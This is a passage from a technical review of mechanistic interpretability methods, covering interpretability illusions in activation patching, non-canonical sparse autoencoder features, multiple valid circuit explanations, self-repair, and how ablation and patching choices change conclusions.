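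Their other case was factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model. A patch along one direction could make it complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect vanished when they removed the ignored part of the direction, and patching the whole MLP layer had little effect. They also found that a popular method of editing facts, which makes a small change to one layer's weights, is close to a patch of this kind in layers 20 to 35. This would explain why Hase and colleagues had found that such edits succeed even in layers where the model doesn't seem to store the fact.

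### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard the results as ordinary facts about distributed representations. A network's activations vary in many directions as its inputs change, and there is no reason for this variation to avoid the directions that the next layer ignores. They also argue that the test for illusions rejects good explanations as well.

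Their example is the third neuron of the toy network, which everyone agrees is the right answer. The part of its direction that affects the output is the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). With inputs of 1 and 5, patching the third neuron gives an output of 5, but they calculate that patching along this vector alone gives 1.8, so by that test the third neuron would be an illusion too.

The 1.8 figure depends on using the vector at its reduced length. A patch that replaces the activation's component along a direction needs a vector of length 1. With that correction the output is 5 and the third neuron passes, but so does (1, 1, 0). The toy network has a single output, so its weights are sensitive to only one direction, (0, 2, 1), and removing the part of either candidate that doesn't affect the output leaves a multiple of that direction. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test doesn't separate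 good candidates from bad in this example, though not quite for the reason they give. In GPT-2 small the output weights are sensitive to 768 directions, so the test can distinguish candidates there.

They also point out that the toy network can be rewritten in rotated coordinates as x − x + x. On this reading, the network copies its input twice and cancels one of the copies, and (1, 1, 0) is a legitimate place to find x. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, but argue that a similar rewriting in GPT-2 would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream, and would be a worse explanation.

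On the IOI task the two groups got nearly the same numbers. Wu and colleagues found an IIA of about 4 percent in the MLP and 70 percent in the residual stream. They interpret 4 percent as a failure to find anything, and object that the logit gap can shrink a lot without any change in behaviour. For example, if the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the patch has removed about half the gap, but the model still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection. They argue that circuits distribute computation over several components, so one that reliably removes half the gap matters even if it can't change the answer on its own.

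Their criticism of Makelov and colleagues' factual recall experiment seems stronger. That experiment trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to force one particular answer, and it may fail on every other fact. The experiment shows that a patch can change an answer without locating the fact, but it doesn't show that a direction trained on many facts and tested on new ones would do the same.

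So neither group thinks we should report name position as a variable that the layer 8 MLP contributes to the IOI task. They still disagree about whether a variable that affects the output only under intervention belongs to the network's algorithm. If two parts of a layer cancel on every real input, the network's ordinary behaviour is consistent with both parts carrying the variable or with neither carrying it. Makelov and colleagues find it unlikely that strong features would cancel almost exactly in layer after layer. I think their random-weights experiment is the best reason to side with them on claims about what a network has learned. Wu and colleagues do not discuss that experiment.

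The reply also contains an example of units changing a conclusion. Wu and colleagues searched for name position in each attention head of layer 8 separately, and IIA was 0 percent for every head. In the combined output of the layer's attention heads, it was about 48 percent. Leaving out heads 6 and 10, which Wang and colleagues had singled out, caused the largest drops, but IIA for those two together was still under 20 percent. Someone who tested only single heads would conclude that no head in layer 8 carries name position, although the variable is present in the attention block as a whole, spread across many heads.

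### How long is the list of features?

An SAE learns its units from the activations alone, so some researchers hoped that a large enough one would find the network's true features and avoid these disputes. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a list of features canonical if it is unique, complete and made up of items that don't break down any further.

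The researchers trained eight SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small at layer 8, with between 768 and 98,304 features. To compare two sizes, they used stitching, which inserts a feature from the larger SAE into the smaller one and measures how well the result reconstructs the activations. If the error falls, the feature has added information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information and the reconstruction now counts it twice, so the researchers replace the smaller SAE's corresponding features with the new one instead of only adding it.

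Testing every combination would take too long, so they counted a feature as new if its cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features (43 percent) in the second-smallest SAE were missing from the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest features in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all the new features reduced the smaller SAE's error by almost 10 percent.

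The 43 percent depends on the cut-off between "new" and "similar", which they chose after exploring the data. For two SAEs on another model, Gemma 2 2B, they set it at 0.4. But the fall in error does not depend on the cut-off, and it supports the main claim that the smaller SAE had missed something.

Some features in the larger SAEs resembled several smaller-SAE features at once, so the larger SAEs were not simply more complete versions of the smaller ones. This apparently happened because combining features lowers the sparsity penalty. For example, if a network represents three colours and three shapes, a small SAE can use six features and activate two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE can use nine features, one for each combination, and activate only one for the same square. This lowers the penalty, even though the nine features contain no more information than the six.

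Leask and colleagues tested whether the features of a large SAE can be broken into parts. They trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to describe each direction. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of a feature's parts, it picked the right feature out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

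The meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so these parts don't fully account for "Einstein". There is also no evidence that the parts are basic, since someone chose the meta-SAE's size too, and its features resembled those of ordinary SAEs of similar size. The study covers two fairly small models and no very large SAEs. Still, "the model has a feature for Einstein" doesn't seem to be a claim about the model alone, because whether it is true depends on how many features the SAE has. SAE size also affected accuracy when Leask and colleagues used the best single feature to classify texts, but the effect varied between datasets. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

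The random seed, which sets an SAE's starting weights, can also change the list. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a 2025 paper whose title states its finding, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. A comparison by Leask and colleagues looks more reassuring, since 94 percent of features had a match above 0.7 between SAEs of the same size. But they do not say whether those SAEs had different seeds, and the figure again depends on the cut-off.

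A feature that appears under only one seed may still correspond to something in the network, because an SAE has a limited number of features and can learn a different selection each time it is trained. Claims that the network lacks something are much weaker, because if one SAE has no feature for deception, an SAE with a different size or seed might have one.

Joshi and colleagues frame the general point as one of identification. Training an SAE yields a sparse description that reconstructs the activations well, and its features may be easy to interpret, but neither fact implies that the description is unique.

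### Naming a direction

Even when a direction has passed every test so far, the researcher still has to say what it stands for, and several names may fit the same data. In the three-digit sum, if x3 is 0 in every input, "x1 + x2" and "the full sum" are equally good names for whatever L carries. They lead to different predictions when x3 is 5.

The name-position direction in GPT-2 has the same problem. In a prompt with two names, if the repeated name comes first, the answer comes second. The direction could therefore represent the position of either the repeated name or the answer, and we can't tell which from two-name prompts. With three names in the opening clause, the position of the repeated name would still leave two candidates for the answer, so the two labels would no longer be interchangeable.

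Joshi and colleagues give a similar example with sentiment and topic. If every change in the training data alters both together, even a method with a mathematical guarantee will recover only a mixture of the two. Calling the result "sentiment" adds an assumption that the data do not support.

Researchers often label a feature by showing a language model the texts on which the feature is most active and asking for a description. They then score the description by how well it predicts the feature's activity on other texts. Joshi and colleagues note that this tests when the feature is active, not what it does, and that such descriptions can score well even on random structure. Wu and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues on GPT-2 XL neurons labelled by GPT-4. Some neurons whose activity closely followed a concept had little or no effect on GPT-2 XL's predictions in tasks that used that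 concept.

Some interpretability researchers go further and conclude that the choice of causal variables is always partly subjective. Causal inference can start only once the variables are defined, and its mathematics can't supply or check those definitions. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán has made the related point that the question "Does obesity cause death?" has no definite answer until someone specifies how a person's weight would change and over what period. The claim "This head makes the model truthful" is just as incomplete. Methods that learn their own variables still depend on judgement, because people choose the algorithm and the data and decide whether the results look sensible.

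On this view, researchers should define each variable in ordinary language, have people check a sample of cases by hand, and publish the labelling procedure with the code. "Helpfulness", for instance, is a different variable from "answering the request without adding to the provider's legal risk". A language model can apply the written definition to thousands of texts, and a critic who disagrees can inspect a hundred of them and propose a better definition.

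The proposal is sensible and takes little effort. Experiments can also help tell a good variable from a bad one, so the argument for the proposal goes too far if it implies that only human judgement can. Removing the ignored part of a direction, or repeating a search with random weights, can provide evidence against a candidate regardless of its label. Agreement between people is also limited evidence, since they may all see the same pattern in an arbitrary group of texts. But someone must say what would count as honesty before any experiment can test the claim that a direction means "honesty".

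### Testing the choice of units

A researcher can test an SAE result by repeating the analysis with at least one smaller and one larger dictionary, and with several seeds at each size. She should compare the conclusions rather than the features, which will often differ. If the claim is that removing a "German scientist" feature makes the model worse at questions about Einstein, she can look for the closest feature in each new SAE, remove it and measure the same effect. Where no close feature exists, she can remove the best small group of features instead. She should report how often the effect recurs and how many features had no match, preferably at more than one similarity cut-off.

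A useful check on a direction is to patch an orthogonal direction in the same subspace, and then the whole subspace. In the toy network, patching (1, 1, 0) raised the output by 2, patching (1, −1, 0) lowered it by 2, and patching both together left it unchanged. A pattern like this suggests that the original direction works only because the patch has separated two effects that normally cancel. In a real network the effects may not add up so neatly. A large subspace also contains many orthogonal directions, so it is better to test a random sample of them than just one. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream where possible, because everything that earlier layers pass on at a given position goes through it.

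To check a label, a second person should describe the same examples without seeing the first person's description. The labellers then need new examples for which the two descriptions give different predictions. If one labeller wrote "Einstein" and the other "German scientists", a text about Max Planck would distinguish the labels, and a text about Einstein's violin may too. Both labellers should predict when the feature will be active and how removing or strengthening it will change the model's output. If the two labels predict equally well on every text anyone can devise, the choice between them is harmless, and the paper can include both.

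## Can several causal graphs fit the same network?

Two researchers can agree on every variable but disagree about how they connect. In the three-digit sum, one might claim that the network adds x1 and x2 first, while the other claims that it adds x2 and x3 first.

"Graph" can mean either the high-level causal model, such as either order of addition, or the network's own wiring. Researchers divide the wiring into nodes (usually attention heads and MLPs) and edges (the connections through which one component receives another's output). A circuit is a part of the wiring graph.

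Choices about either graph affect the answer. For the swap in the opening example, the output should be 8 under the first order of addition and 2 under the second, so the same network output can confirm one and refute the other. The researcher also chooses how finely to divide the wiring graph. Automated circuit searches usually decide once whether to keep each connection and apply that decision at every position in the text. Two tasks that use the same connection at different words then appear to share a circuit, though a finer graph might separate them.

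### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether only one explanation of a network's behaviour meets the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability. A language model has too many candidate explanations to list, so they trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

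They first searched from circuit to algorithm. They removed every possible combination of neurons and connections, ran what was left as a network of its own, and found 85 subnetworks, or circuits, that still made no errors. They then looked for logic gates that each neuron could be computing. A gate was accepted if they could split the neuron's activations into a "false" range and a "true" range that matched it. On average, each circuit had 536 valid ways to assign gates to all its neurons, which makes over 45,000 interpretations of one network.

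One neuron can have several valid names because the researcher chooses where to split its range. An invented network shows how this happens. It takes inputs a and b, each 0 or 1, and computes

h1 = a + b

h2 = max(0, a + b − 0.5)

output = 3·h1 − 4·h2

The output is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Each hidden neuron takes three values, depending on whether zero, one or two inputs are 1. If the researcher sets the threshold between false and true just above the lowest value, the neuron computes OR, and if she sets it just below the highest, it computes AND. She could therefore say that h1 is OR and h2 is AND, or the reverse, with the output being "OR but not AND" in both cases. Both descriptions match the network on all four input combinations.

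An interchange intervention can distinguish the two descriptions. If the base is (0, 0) and the source is (0, 1), swapping h1 changes it to 1 and leaves h2 at 0. The output is then 3, which counts as true if the cut-off is 0.5. The first description predicts this, because OR has become true while AND is still false. The second predicts "false", because both of its gates are still false after the swap. The first description also predicts the correct result for every other possible swap of a single hidden neuron.

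Swaps are therefore a stricter test than matching activations to names, but more than one explanation passed this test too. To search from algorithm to circuit, Méloux and colleagues started with a formula for XOR and looked for neurons whose swaps matched it with an IIA of 1. Of the 56 XOR formulas at the depth they considered, they tried only two on their main example. The network implemented both perfectly, and they found 159 ways of assigning the gates to neurons.

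They then repeated both searches on many networks trained on various gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. These counts exclude networks where the search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one valid assignment of an algorithm to neurons.

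It is hard to know how much of this applies to language models. Two true-or-false inputs allow only 16 pairs of base and source, apart from some random noise that the researchers added, so few tests could rule out a wrong explanation. The number of explanations also fell when they trained a network on more gates at once, up to four. They had expected this, since a network with more to do should have less spare capacity. However, they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. The full network must have at least that many, since a researcher can always keep the earlier layers whole. But the search was possible because those last layers were only three neurons wide, far narrower than the layers of a language model.

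Méloux and colleagues accept that several explanations may serve equally well if the purpose is to predict or control the network. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Someone who wants to know which algorithm the network actually runs needs stricter criteria. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't seem to be enough, because it would be odd to reject a completely different account for having one extra node, and sparsity did not single out one explanation in the paper's experiments. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out and to pass several different kinds of test.

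The practical view is reasonable as long as the rival explanations make the same predictions in the cases that matter, but two explanations with perfect scores may predict different results for an input or intervention that nobody has tried.

### Rival ways to add three numbers

Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers. None of the pairwise sums fitted the middle layers perfectly, but x1 + x2 fitted best. They think this is because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so at the second number it has access to the first but not the third.

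The scores may be partial because the network has reached different stages of the sum for different inputs. Pîslar and colleagues therefore let the high-level graph depend on the input. In their illustration, the network computes x1 + x2 first when x1 is at most 3, x2 + x3 first when x1 is between 4 and 6, and the full sum directly when x1 is above 6.

To find out which inputs fit which graph, they ran swaps in both directions between every pair of the 1,000 possible inputs and recorded how many succeeded. A greedy search then assigned each candidate variable as many inputs as possible while keeping IIA above a chosen threshold. Inputs that fit no candidate went to the trivial model, "output = full sum".

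A search that maximised IIA alone would assign every input to the trivial model, which passes every swap and so has an IIA of 1. Pîslar and colleagues therefore also report strength, the share of inputs assigned to a model with some internal structure. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives a strength of 0.

At layer 7, combinations of variables explained more inputs than any single variable when the required IIA was 0.9 or higher. At 0.8, the difference disappeared. The required IIA also mattered in a second task, which asked GPT-2 small to evaluate short logical expressions. One can evaluate "not (A and B)" by working out the bracket and then negating it, or by using De Morgan's laws and working out "(not A) or (not B)". With a required IIA of 1, the single variables tested explained at most half of the 64 possible inputs, while one combination explained 75 percent and another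 88 percent. With a required IIA of 0.8, every candidate explained all 64. A researcher who accepts an IIA of 0.8 could therefore present any of them as the explanation of the whole task.

Some of the gain from combining models probably comes from selection. The search assigns inputs to a graph based on which swaps succeeded on those same inputs, and having more candidates gives it more chances to find a good match. A researcher can test the assignment on new inputs only if it is a rule, such as "x1 is at most 3", rather than a list of inputs.

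### Where does a graph fail?

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) add this missing step in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They too divide the inputs into those a hypothesis explains and those it doesn't, but then train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

Their first example is a GPT-2 small model fine-tuned to compute "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C each depend on whether two particular words in the prompt match. The formula "(A or C) and (B or C)" always gives the same answers, so accuracy can't show which formula the network follows. They first tested a deliberately crude hypothesis, that a certain location in layer 7 carries the final answer, and found an IIA of about 0.78.

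They then linked any two inputs for which the swap worked in both directions, and looked for a large group in which at least 98 percent of the pairs were linked. In the group they found, "A and B" was false, so the final answer was C. The inputs outside the group had "A and B" true. This suggests that the location carries C and not the answer, and a short calculation supports this. If A, B and C are each true half the time, as in their data, and the location carries only C, then the network and the hypothesis both give "true" whenever the source's C is true. When the source's C is false, they agree only if "A and B" has the same value in base and source, which happens 62.5 percent of the time. The expected IIA is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625, or about 0.81, which is close to what they measured.

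An imperfect score led Li and colleagues to a better graph. They repeated the procedure for "A and B", which they located elsewhere in the network, and concluded that the network computes "A and B" and combines it with C.

They also applied the method to Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Each prompt contained ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", then a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24 percent of input pairs were interchangeable. The hypothesis worked for the first three statements and the last one, but failed for the six in the middle. On new prompts, a classifier using only the position picked out a set with an IIA of 90 percent. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had already found the weakness in the middle by looking at each position separately, which is some evidence that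 the automatic method finds real failures.

A high score within a group of inputs is evidence for a graph only if the correct answers within that group vary. In the logic task, the answer is always "true" when "A and B" is true, so swaps within that group can hardly fail. Li and colleagues had a similar result when they studied how Llama 3.1 8B represents the language spoken in a city. Overall IIA was only 14.3 percent, but it was about 98 percent among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. A swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as "English", so it would succeed even if the subspace had nothing to do with language. They accept that the subspace captures a few clusters of cities and not language in general.

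### Backup pathways

So far, researchers have compared descriptions of an unchanged network. Ablation makes such comparisons harder because removing one component can change what the others do.

Suppose head A adds 3 points to the right name's score. Head B adds nothing while A is active, but adds 2.5 points when A is missing. Ablating A alone lowers the score by only 0.5, ablating B alone doesn't lower it, and ablating both lowers it by 3. A researcher who tested the heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters much, although together they account for the whole effect.

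Researchers who infer a circuit from ablations assume that removing A deletes A's connections and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged, which is false in this example. A complete graph would include an edge from A to B, but the edge is invisible in ordinary runs because A is always active. The Backup Name Mover Heads in the IOI circuit seemed to behave this way. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes the same behaviour more generally, and reports that it weakens the link between two measures of a component's importance, its direct effect on the output and the total effect of removing it. For head A in this example, these are 3 and 0.5.

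Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found such compensation across several families of models, on general text as well as narrow tasks like IOI. It was usually incomplete but sometimes more than made up for the loss, and it varied a lot between prompts, so researchers can't correct for it by adding a fixed amount to every ablation result.

They also identified two causes that don't require a spare copy of the missing head. One is the final LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream before the model produces its output, so removing one contribution can enlarge the others. The other is a small set of neurons that normally cancel part of the head's contribution and cancel less when the head is gone.

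*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) takes this further for the IOI task, arguing that the compensation comes from an opposition between heads that already exists in the intact model. In its account, the seven heads that follow its proposed law all oppose the heads that promote the right name. Removing a promoting head also removes the reason for the opposition to it, which looks like a backup switching on. If this is right, the seemingly new edge existed before the ablation and was missing from the published graph, so researchers may be able to find it without an ablation.

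Redundancy of either kind makes the result of a circuit search partly arbitrary. A common method, ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), goes through a network's connections one at a time and cuts any whose removal barely changes the output. If either of two routes is enough for the task, ACDC cuts the first one it tests, then keeps the other because the task now depends on it. Testing them in the opposite order would produce a different circuit from the same network.

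### Are different circuits different mechanisms?

If this accounts for most of the variety, many different circuits may describe one mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) make the best case for this view in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They used a copying task in which the model sees five words followed by a sixth, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and must produce the sixth. The words came from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture of all four. For each of the five conditions, they drew three sets of prompts and ran ACDC on each set with five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

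In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared on average only 37 percent of their combined connections, but two circuits from the same band shared only 38 percent. The low overlap between bands therefore doesn't by itself suggest that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

To test what the differences do, they took the connections that ACDC had selected for only one condition, added them to the core that all five conditions shared, and measured how much accuracy rose. The gain in the other conditions was 81 to 97 percent of the gain in the condition the connections came from. Circuits from different draws of the same band also performed almost equally well on each other's prompts, even where only 21 percent of their connections appeared in all three draws.

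The result also depends on how researchers combine circuits. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the connections that appeared in all five conditions, those connections recovered 14 percent of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model. The connections that appeared in at least three conditions recovered nearly all of it in every model except the smallest. Keeping only the connections that all the circuits share therefore seems a poor way to find what the circuits have in common.

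To check that their test could detect two mechanisms, they trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that copying depended on the attention heads and the memorised answers on the MLPs. The same procedure now gave the opposite result, as circuits for the two cues overlapped much less than repeated circuits for one cue, and the connections specific to one cue did not help with the other.

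This control makes the main result much more convincing, though some of the supporting evidence is weaker. Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped activations between prompts from different bands, and IIA was at least 0.94 in the four larger models. But those scores come from each model's best layer, which was always a late one, such as layer 23 of 24. By then the activation probably contains the finished answer, in which case the high IIA only supports the trivial model again.

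Whole circuits were also less interchangeable than individual connections. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words scored 92 percent on more common words, while circuits for common words scored 72 percent on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. On a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a noun, ACDC again found different circuits whose connections transferred well, but without this asymmetry. The researchers claim only that different connections are not enough to show different mechanisms. They can't tell whether the model contains several independent routes or ACDC keeps choosing different parts of one.

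The opposite mistake is also possible, because a single circuit can contain two mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and searched for one circuit in Llama 3.1 8B that handled both. They scored faithfulness so that 1 means the full model's performance and 0 means that of a model with everything ablated:

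| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The first two rows suggest that different mechanisms do the two jobs, and 98 percent of the mixed circuit's connections appeared in at least one of the separate circuits. Someone who saw only the last row might think that one mechanism does both.

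Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote variants of each task that changed the sentence structure, complexity or subject matter, and tested whether the circuit for one variant worked on another. Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. The IOI task in GPT-2 small had seven pairs, none of which transferred in both directions. "The IOI circuit" may therefore be a circuit for particular kinds of IOI prompt.

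These results are compatible with those of Bayat Makou and colleagues, who kept the form of the prompt fixed and changed only how common the words were. Rai and colleagues made larger changes and used a stricter standard, counting any loss beyond sampling noise as a failure. One-way transfer is also ambiguous, since one circuit may contain the other. It seems fair to expect a single mechanism when only the vocabulary changes, and to treat the question as open when the sentence structure changes.

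### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

It may be possible to tell whether two mechanisms are the same without first describing either. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. No one can list every such network, so they produce a sample by altering the parts of each model outside its circuit. They check whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variants more closely than those of the other model. The resulting score, called congruity, is close to 1 if they can't tell the two apart this way, and 0 if a model always resembles its own variants more.

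They tested this on networks with known algorithms. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They designed six solutions, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 networks for each. Networks with the same solution had high congruity. The average congruity was 0.43 across the four sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions. Congruity therefore captured partial similarity between related solutions, which a yes-or-no test would have missed.

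On the IOI task, average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found that the two families solve the task differently. A few pairs across the families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva aren't sure why.

For language models, this method depends on already having a good circuit. If the published circuit omits a backup pathway, altering components outside the circuit may change the mechanism, and the variants would then no longer implement the same interpretation. Congruity can support a claim that two mechanisms match, but the circuits themselves still need to be tested.

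### Testing rival graphs

A researcher who claims that a network first computes x1 + x2 should also test the alternatives x2 + x3 and x1 + x3, using the same kind of alignment map, the same number of dimensions and the same training swaps. She should report all the scores in one table, along with the trivial model's score. An IIA of 0.80 for x1 + x2 is much stronger evidence for x1 + x2 over the alternatives if they score 0.30 than if they score 0.78.

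The researcher should then look at the swaps where the rival graphs predict different outputs. These are easy to find for the three-digit sum. The graphs for x1 + x2 and x2 + x3 predict the same output only if x1 and x3 change by the same amount between base and source, which happens in about 7 percent of random swaps. Tasks with two possible answers are harder, because rival graphs often agree by chance. If two graphs agree on 90 percent of the swaps, both could have an IIA of at least 0.90 on the same network, and only the other 10 percent of swaps could distinguish them. The researcher should report the results on those swaps separately.

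Two causal graphs sometimes give the same answer on every ordinary input, as "(A and B) or C" and "(A or C) and (B or C)" do. The right swap may still distinguish them. Suppose a location in the network carries either C or "A or C". Take a base input in which A, B and C are all false and a source input in which only C is true, then replace the location's value in the base run with its value from the source run. The answer becomes true if the location carries C, but stays false if it carries "A or C", because "B or C" is still false in the base.

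For circuits, the equivalent test is to run each one on the inputs used to find the others. The researcher should keep only the selected connections, because keeping all of a selected component's outgoing connections can make a circuit look far more faithful than it is. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search at least three times, or at least five for models with a billion or more parameters, and keeping the connections that most runs select. Where backup pathways are likely, the researcher should also ablate suspected backups together with the components they might replace.

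If two graphs pass every test that anyone can devise, the paper should present both and claim only the predictions on which they agree.

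## How much depends on the kind of intervention?

Whether a circuit or a causal graph passes its test also depends on how the researcher intervenes. Later layers always receive some vector from an attention head, so "removing" the head means replacing its output with another vector. The researcher must also decide whether to break a working run or repair a broken one, which prompts to take replacement activations from, and how to score the result.

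### What should replace the missing part?

Suppose a component outputs 7 when the right answer is "yes" and 5 when it is "no", and the two answers are equally common. The rest of the network subtracts 6, so a positive score means "yes". On a "yes" input, the score is 7 − 6 = 1. Researchers have several ways to take the component out:

| Method | What replaces the 7 | Score | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
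| Zero ablation | 0 | −6 | What if the component contributed nothing at all? |
| Mean ablation | 6, its average | 0 | What if it gave its usual output and ignored the input? |
| Resample ablation | 5 or 7, from a random input | −1 or 1 | What if it responded to some other input? |
| Swap with the other class | 5 | −1 | What if it responded to an input with the opposite answer? |
| Noise | 7 plus a random number | 1 on average | What if its output became less reliable? |
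| Optimal ablation | The best constant, here 6 | 0 | How well could the network do if the component carried no information about the input? |

The component's estimated contribution is 7 points under zero ablation, 2 under the swap, and 1 under mean ablation. Most of the drop under zero ablation is unrelated to distinguishing "yes" from "no". It happens because zero ablation also removes the component's usual output, which the rest of the network relies on when it subtracts 6. Mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies across a chosen set of inputs, so their results depend on that set. If 90 percent of the inputs were "yes", the component's average output would be 6.8, and mean ablation would lower the score on a "yes" input by only 0.2.

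Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. It can delete information that the network needs, or it can "spoof" the later layers by passing them false or contradictory information. In the example, the fall from 1 to 0 is deletion, and the further fall to −1 under the swap is spoofing, because the network now has positive evidence for "no". Li and Janson want to measure deletion alone, so they use gradient descent to find the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the full model's. In the example, the best constant is the average if closeness is measured by squared error, but in a network with non-linear layers it generally won't be.

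Li and Janson tested each attention head and MLP in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11 percent of the loss from zero ablation, 18 percent of the loss from resampling and 33 percent of the loss from mean ablation. They conclude that the older methods mostly measure spoofing. Some of this gap is guaranteed, because optimal ablation by definition has the lowest loss of any replacement that ignores the input. The methods' rankings of the components are more informative. Li and Janson compared each ranking with the one they got by swapping in activations from matched prompts with different names. The rank correlation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and only 0.59 for zero ablation. Setting activations to zero therefore changes which components look important as well as how important they look.

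The choice of ablation also changed how good the hand-built IOI circuit looked. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size found by automatic search had a loss 29 percent lower than the circuit Wang and colleagues built by hand. Under mean, resample and matched-prompt ablation, automatic searches found circuits with fewer connections and a loss 84 to 85 percent lower. Whether the hand-built circuit is close to the best for its size therefore depends on the ablation. Li and Janson count the smaller gap in favour of their method, optimal ablation, because they think a circuit based on careful study ought to do well. But someone who wants to know whether the hand-built circuit is right can't use that argument, because it assumes the circuit is right. The definition of optimal ablation also doesn't require the constant to resemble an activation the component would ever produce.

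### Restoring and corrupting

Researchers can copy activations in either direction between a run on a clean prompt and a run on a corrupted prompt. In denoising, they copy a clean activation into the corrupted run to see whether the right answer comes back. In noising, they copy a corrupted activation into the clean run to see whether the right answer disappears. The corruption need not involve any random noise. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use logic gates to show why the two directions are not symmetric.

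Let Y depend on two components, A and B, which are both 1 in the clean run and both 0 in the corrupted run:

| Run | A, B | Y = A OR B | Y = A AND B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with A restored | 1, 0 | 1 (full recovery) | 0 (no effect) |
| Clean, with A corrupted | 0, 1 | 1 (no effect) | 0 (total loss) |

Restoring A tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, and corrupting A tests whether it is necessary to keep it. A is sufficient but not necessary in an OR gate, and necessary but not sufficient in an AND gate. The claim "A is responsible for Y" could describe either result, and a reader who assumes the other one would be wrong about both gates. Transformers probably contain both patterns, since redundant heads behave like an OR gate, while a head that needs an earlier head's output behaves more like an AND gate.

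*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds a third gate, the ADDER, in which each input supplies part of the output and both directions of patching find every input. It then shows that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains every input to each AND gate but only one input to each OR gate. The smallest complete circuit, meaning one whose removal destroys the behaviour, contains every input to each OR gate but only one input to each AND gate. Two researchers with these different aims could therefore publish different circuits for the same network without either making a mistake.

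Restoring can also miss the earlier steps of a computation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", using one head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and one neuron that combines the two words. Restoring the neuron alone brings "Prize" back, because the neuron's clean value already reflects all the earlier steps, but restoring the head alone has no effect. Restoring therefore reveals only the last step, much as the full sum reached a perfect IIA at every layer of the network that adds three numbers. Corrupting reveals the head, the neuron and both words.

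The direction of patching also matters when testing whether a whole circuit is sufficient. One test restores the circuit's clean activations in a corrupted run, and another corrupts everything outside the circuit in a clean run. In the restoring test, clean information can leave the circuit, pass through components that the circuit omits and still reach the output. The corrupting test blocks those routes, so it is the better test of a claim that the circuit is sufficient on its own.

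### Where do the replacement activations come from?

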